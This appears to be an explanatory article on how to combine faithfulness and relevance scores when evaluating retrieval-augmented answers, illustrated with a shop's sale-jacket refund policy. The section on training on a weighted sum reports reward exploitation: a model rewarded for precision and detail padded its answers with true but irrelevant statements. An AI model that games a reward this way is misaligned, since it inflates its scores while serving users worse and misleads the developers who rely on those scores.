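A developer with a faithfulness score and a relevance score for each answer still has to decide which answers to accept and which version of the system to keep. They can report both scores, average them, require a pass on each, or rank the two criteria and compare answers on the more important one first.

The table applies these rules to four replies to the customer with the sale jacket. Faithfulness is the share of a reply's claims that the source supports, and a reply passes the faithfulness check only if the source supports every claim. Relevance is 1 if the reply, read literally, addresses the question, and 0 if it doesn't.

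| Reply | Faithfulness, relevance | Average | Pass on each | Rank, faithfulness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded." | 1, 1 | 1 | Pass | 1st |
| "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Exchanges are free." | 0.67, 1 | 0.83 | Fail | 3rd |
| "Refunds are paid to the original card within 5 working days of the return's arrival." | 1, 0 | 0.5 | Fail | 2nd |
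| "Yes, as store credit within 14 days." | 0, 1 | 0.5 | Fail | 4th |

The rules give different results for every reply except the best one. Averaging gives an invented promise the same score as a true but unhelpful sentence. The pass rule rejects the reply about free exchanges along with the two much worse ones. Ranking by faithfulness puts a reply that doesn't address the question above one that answers it correctly but adds an unsupported detail.

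### Reporting both scores

Reporting both scores is best for finding faults because it keeps the most information. Bal and Puhan recommend it because their system scored highest on faithfulness when it had no context.

The 2025 LiveRAG contest scored each entry separately for correctness and faithfulness. According to *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), a few teams had negative faithfulness scores, and one of them had drastically shortened the passages it gave its model. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) describes an entry that scored 0.929 for correctness but only 0.043 for faithfulness. Its team had overlooked a 300-word limit on answers while tuning the system. When the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 500 of the answers again, faithfulness was 0.702 for the full versions and 0.336 for the shortened ones.

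An average would have made this problem much harder to notice. *RAGtifier* (2025), another paper about the contest, gives a judge prompt in which correctness runs from −1 to 2 and faithfulness from −1 to 1. Converting the entry's scores from those ranges to a scale of 0 to 1 gives 0.64 for correctness and 0.52 for faithfulness, which average to an unremarkable 0.58.

But two averages over a whole test set don't tell a developer how many answers are good in both ways. Cheng and colleagues describe a benchmark of questions about images, in which a judge gives each response two verdicts. One is whether the response covers the essential facts on a list that people wrote. The other is whether it avoids contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 passed on coverage for 59.9% of questions and on contradiction for 64.7%. From these figures alone, the share of responses that passed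 both could be anything in this range:

$$59.9 + 64.7 - 100 = 24.6\% \;\le\; \text{both} \;\le\; 59.9\%$$

GPT-5 actually passed both tests on 44.1% of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered more of the facts (67.7%) but contradicted them more often, passing the contradiction test on only 58.8% of questions. It passed both tests on 46.9%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-5's result. A developer who reports two averages should therefore also report the share of answers that pass both tests.

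### Averaging, and training on a weighted sum

In an average, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. With equal weights, ten points of relevance count as much as ten points of faithfulness, but a shop wouldn't accept a false promise just because it addresses the question.

Each score's actual influence on the average may also differ from the weight the developer chose. Scores from the Ragas relevance formula can bunch together, because a perfect answer may get only about 0.9 and a poor one on a similar topic may score only slightly lower. If relevance varies between 0.8 and 0.95 across a set of answers while faithfulness varies between 0 and 1, faithfulness almost entirely determines the average.

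The harmonic mean, which *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* uses to combine precision with recall, is 0 if either score is 0. It gives 0.8 to the reply about free exchanges and 0 to the two worst replies. That is an improvement, but it still doesn't distinguish the reply that misleads the customer from the one that merely doesn't help.

Training is a harder test of a combined score, because a model in training will exploit whatever the score leaves out. The reward from Chen and colleagues is a weighted sum of factual precision, detail and relevance. They trained copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with different parts of the reward switched on. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over six sets of questions.

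| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone made the answers far more accurate but less useful. The answers contained more correct facts than before, so the model didn't become more accurate just by saying less. The reward divides by the number of claims plus 1, which penalises very short answers and may have discouraged the model from giving them. Chen and colleagues think the win rate fell because some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

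Rewarding detail as well made this worse. The model had the highest precision in the table, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that it had added general statements that were true but not very relevant. A developer who looked only at precision and the number of correct facts would have considered the model very successful.

Controlling for length doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model to prefer the more precise of two answers to the same question. The two answers differed in length by no more than about 10%, so that the model wouldn't just learn to be brief. Precision rose by 22.8 points, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

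Adding relevance to the precision reward raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. An answer received an extra 0.1 if a judge preferred it to the original model's answer, the same reward as for a ten-percentage-point increase in precision. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. It improved in both precision and detail, although the reward did not directly include detail.

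The results also show how much the weights matter. At the higher weight on detail, going from 30 correct facts to 60 earned

$$0.1 \times (\log 61 - \log 31) \approx 0.07$$

which is most of what the model could earn by writing a better answer. The win rate fell below 50% again. At a tenth of that weight, it stayed just above. A weighted sum can work, but a developer has to find suitable weights by testing them, and the weights may not suit another system.

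This evidence is limited because the precision score measures factuality rather than faithfulness, the relevance part rewards whichever answer a judge model rates better overall, and people didn't check the results. But Chen and colleagues used different judge models for training and for the final test, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from the model learning what one judge model rates highly.

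### Requiring a pass on each

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark credits a response only if the document supports all of it and it adequately addresses the request. Jacovi and colleagues give examples of responses that are fully supported but too vague to count. In one, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report full of statistics, and is told that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". In another, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges". In the shop example, a similar reply would be "We have rules about returning sale items."

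To catch these, Jacovi and colleagues give a judge model the request, the response and a baseline response. The judge lists the instructions in the request, including implied ones, and ranks them by importance. It then checks the response against each instruction and rates the response as having no issues, minor issues or major issues. In version 1 of the benchmark, three judges did this, and a response was ineligible only if all three found major issues. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate, however well supported it is.

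The test had little effect on the scores, but it changed which model ranked first. Jacovi and colleagues report a drop of 1% to 5%, and the averages they publish for each model fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash led an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 85.8% to 85.6% before the test and trailed it by 82.9% to 83.6% afterward. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points, so either lead could be due to chance.

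The small effect isn't good evidence that ineligible responses were rare, because the judges missed most of them. On a test set of 450 responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 74% and GPT-4o missed 81%. Since all three had to agree, together they could catch no more than GPT-4o caught alone, which was about 19%. If their mistakes were independent, they would catch only

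$$0.373 \times 0.26 \times 0.193 \approx 2\%$$

These miss rates assume that "positive" means "ineligible" in the published results, because the accuracy figures fit a set of 150 positive and 300 negative responses, and ineligible responses are more likely to be the smaller group. If "positive" meant "eligible", the three judges would have unanimously rejected at least 17% of the eligible responses, which is hard to reconcile with such small falls in the scores.

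Requiring all three judges to agree protects good responses. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 5.3% of the eligible responses, so the three judges can't have wrongly agreed to flag more than that. But the scores fell by less than 5.3 points on average, so false alarms alone could account for the whole fall. The results don't show how many vague responses kept full marks.

Version 2 still tests eligibility, using its two new judges. Cheng and colleagues publish error rates for these judges on grounding, but not on eligibility.

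A stricter test would catch more vague answers but reject more good ones, and requiring two passes adds the judges' false alarms together. If the faithfulness judge wrongly rejects a good answer with probability $a$, the relevance judge does so with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent, a good answer fails with probability

$$1 - (1-a)(1-r)$$

GPT-5 wrongly rejected 27% of the faithful responses in Google's test, and the TruLens relevance judge wrongly rejected 34% of the relevant answers in Snowflake's. If those errors were independent, a rule requiring answers to pass both checks would reject 52% of good answers. The two tests used very different texts, so a shop's rate could be much lower, but the shop should measure it before using the rule to block replies.

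Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a pass rule of this kind for live systems, which it announced in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations & safeguard apps* (2024). Bedrock is its service for running language models, and a guardrail is a filter between the model and the user. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the filter gives each response a grounding score and a relevance score, and the developer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each. If both thresholds are 0.7, the filter blocks a response that scores 0.95 for grounding and 0.6 for relevance. The developer can also set the filter to record the failure without blocking the response.

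AWS illustrates the two scores with a source that gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. When a user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" should get a low relevance score. Separate thresholds are useful because a shop may want to be strict about invented policies but tolerant of replies that are slightly off topic.

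A threshold is only meaningful for the judge it was set for, though. AWS offers two versions of the check. The Classic version lowers the grounding score for any information the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard version can handle both. The same reply can therefore score differently in each, and AWS advises developers to test their thresholds again if they switch. It suggests starting both thresholds at 0.7 for Standard systems that have to converse or reason.

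The relevance check processes a response in chunks, and if one chunk is relevant, the whole response counts as relevant. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's customer asks about the fees for a checking account, and the response also covers charges for domestic and international transfers. AWS still classes it as grounded and relevant. Padding a relevant answer therefore doesn't lower its relevance score, and each extra sentence that the source supports could raise the grounding score if that score behaves like an average.

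### Ranking the criteria in order

Two separate scores don't tell a developer which of two answers is better if one is more relevant and the other more faithful. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, resolve this by comparing answers on one criterion at a time:

1. If one response refuses and the other answers, the better one depends on whether the context contains an answer.
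2. If both answer, the more faithful one is better.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one is better.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise one is better.

ContextualJudgeBench tests whether judge models can follow this order. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each meant to differ at one stage and be equal at the earlier ones. For some of the completeness pairs, a language model took a good answer, removed the material from certain sources and expanded the rest. This made the answer less complete without making it shorter or less faithful.

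A judge compares each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time, and has to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It correctly preferred an answer to a refusal 96% of the time when the context contained an answer, but correctly preferred the refusal in only 48.4% of pairs when the context didn't. On conciseness in question answering it scored 15.3%, worse than guessing, probably because judge models tend to favour longer responses.

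Some of the correct verdicts were also based on the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations from six judges and check which criterion each correct verdict was based on. Counting only the correct verdicts based on the right criterion lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Judges usually had the right reason for verdicts about refusals and faithfulness, but often not for verdicts about completeness and conciseness. Telling the judge which criterion to use, without the rest of the order of criteria, helped only a little. These models are old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

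But even a perfect judge would give some strange results with this order, because no stage removes answers to a different question. "Refunds are paid to the original card within 5 working days of the return's arrival" is a response rather than a refusal, so it goes straight to the comparison of faithfulness, where it beats "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Exchanges are free."

Later criteria also count only when there is a tie. If faithfulness is a share of claims, one answer might score 0.95 and another 0.96, and completeness would then have no effect. The developer could treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking go round in a circle. Suppose differences of less than 0.05 in faithfulness count as ties:

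| Reply | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.5 |

A ties with B on faithfulness and wins on completeness, and B beats C in the same way. But C beats A because its faithfulness score is 0.08 higher, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. Sorting replies into fixed levels avoids this circular ranking. For example, the shop could remove replies that don't address the question, rank those with no unsupported claims above the rest, and then order each group by completeness.

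Another option is to train a model to produce a single score from examples that already combine the criteria. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) did this with 4,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer both addressed the question and agreed with the documents. The rejected answer either didn't address the question, or addressed it with claims that the documents didn't support. When the documents contained no answer, the preferred response was a refusal.

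The best model from Coman and colleagues scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. This isn't directly comparable with o1's 55.3%, because the model scores each response separately and would get 50% by guessing, which is more than o1 would. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the model achieved about 50% and o1 about 40%. When Coman and colleagues trained the same models without the documents, accuracy fell to between 52% and 57%, so the models had been using the documents and not just the style of the responses.

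A single trained score is convenient for choosing the best of several draft replies. It is less useful for fixing a system, because a developer can't tell from a low score whether the reply contains claims the source doesn't support or fails to answer the question.

### Checking the claims that answer the question

All of these rules can fail even if both scores are right. Suppose the customer with the sale jacket might get either of these replies:

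- "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Other orders can be returned within 30 days. Return shipping is free."
- "Yes, you can get your money back. Orders may be returned within 30 days of delivery. Refunds are paid to the original card within 5 working days."

Each reply makes four claims, and the policy supports three of them, so both score 0.75 for faithfulness. Both also address the question, so both should pass a relevance measure that ignores truth. But the reply about free shipping is wrong only about a detail, while the other reply gets the answer itself wrong.

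No rule that uses only these two scores can distinguish the replies, because both replies have the same scores. Each reply's two scores average 0.875. Both replies pass if the thresholds are 0.7, both fail if every claim needs support, and they tie if ranked by faithfulness. To distinguish them, a judge has to check whether the source supports the claims that answer the question.

Let $A$ be the set of claims that answer the question, and $V$ the set of claims that the policy supports. If $A$ is empty, the reply isn't relevant. Otherwise, the support for the answer is

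$$F_A = \frac{|A \cap V|}{|A|}$$

In the reply about free shipping, the claim that answers the question is that sale items can't be refunded. In the other reply, it is that the customer can get the money back.

| Reply | Answering claims supported | Other claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded…" | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| "Yes, you can get your money back…" | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 |

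*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark from the company Mercor, uses a similar approach. It has 400 hidden tasks on shopping, food, gaming and home projects, each with a list of criteria. In one published example, a man wants two laptops for no more than 800 Canadian dollars that can run a particular game. At least one criterion in each task is a "hurdle" that represents the user's main goal, and a response that fails it scores 0 for the whole task. A response therefore can't earn points for a low price if it recommends a product the user didn't ask for.

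For gaming and shopping, a judge then scores the response on each criterion. If the response doesn't meet the criterion, it scores 0. If it does, and the criterion depends on a fact such as a price, the judge checks the web pages that the model used. A supported claim scores 1 and an unsupported one scores −1, so a model should leave out a detail that is probably unsupported.

Among the ten models tested in late November 2025, GPT 5.1 passed 70.8% of its grounding checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0%. Their average scores per check were therefore about +0.42 and −0.24, so Gemini would have done better on those criteria by leaving the details out. Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 on food, gaming and home projects. But on shopping, where 74% of the criteria need a grounding check, Gemini scored 28.1% and Opus scored 29.5%, a difference well within the margins of error.

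The judge checks support only for claims that meet a criterion, so these pass rates don't measure the faithfulness of whole responses. For the same reason, models that met more of the requests received more checks, from about 2,500 for Opus 4.1 to 4,200 for o3 Pro. There were also a few known errors in reading the wide variety of websites.

A claim outside the criteria gets no check at all. If the shop used this method and its criteria covered only the refund, "Return shipping is free" would cost the system nothing, although a customer who believed it might have to pay for postage. The shop therefore needs to check the other claims too:

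1. A judge lists the claims that answer the customer's question, including any that the reply only implies. If there are none, the reply fails on relevance.
2. The judge checks those claims against the policy. If any of them lacks support, the reply fails on faithfulness.
3. The judge checks the remaining claims, and the shop decides how many unsupported ones to tolerate.

Requiring the judge to name the answering claim before checking it also prevents the problem that arises when the two judges read a reply such as "Orders may be returned within 30 days of delivery" differently. If the judge names the implied yes, the policy contradicts it, and if the judge takes the words literally, nothing in the reply answers the question.

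The method depends on the judge picking the right claims, which may be hard in a long reply that answers several questions or attaches conditions to its answer. Before the shop uses the method to block replies, its staff should take a sample of replies, mark the claims that answer the customer's question, and compare their choices with the judge's.
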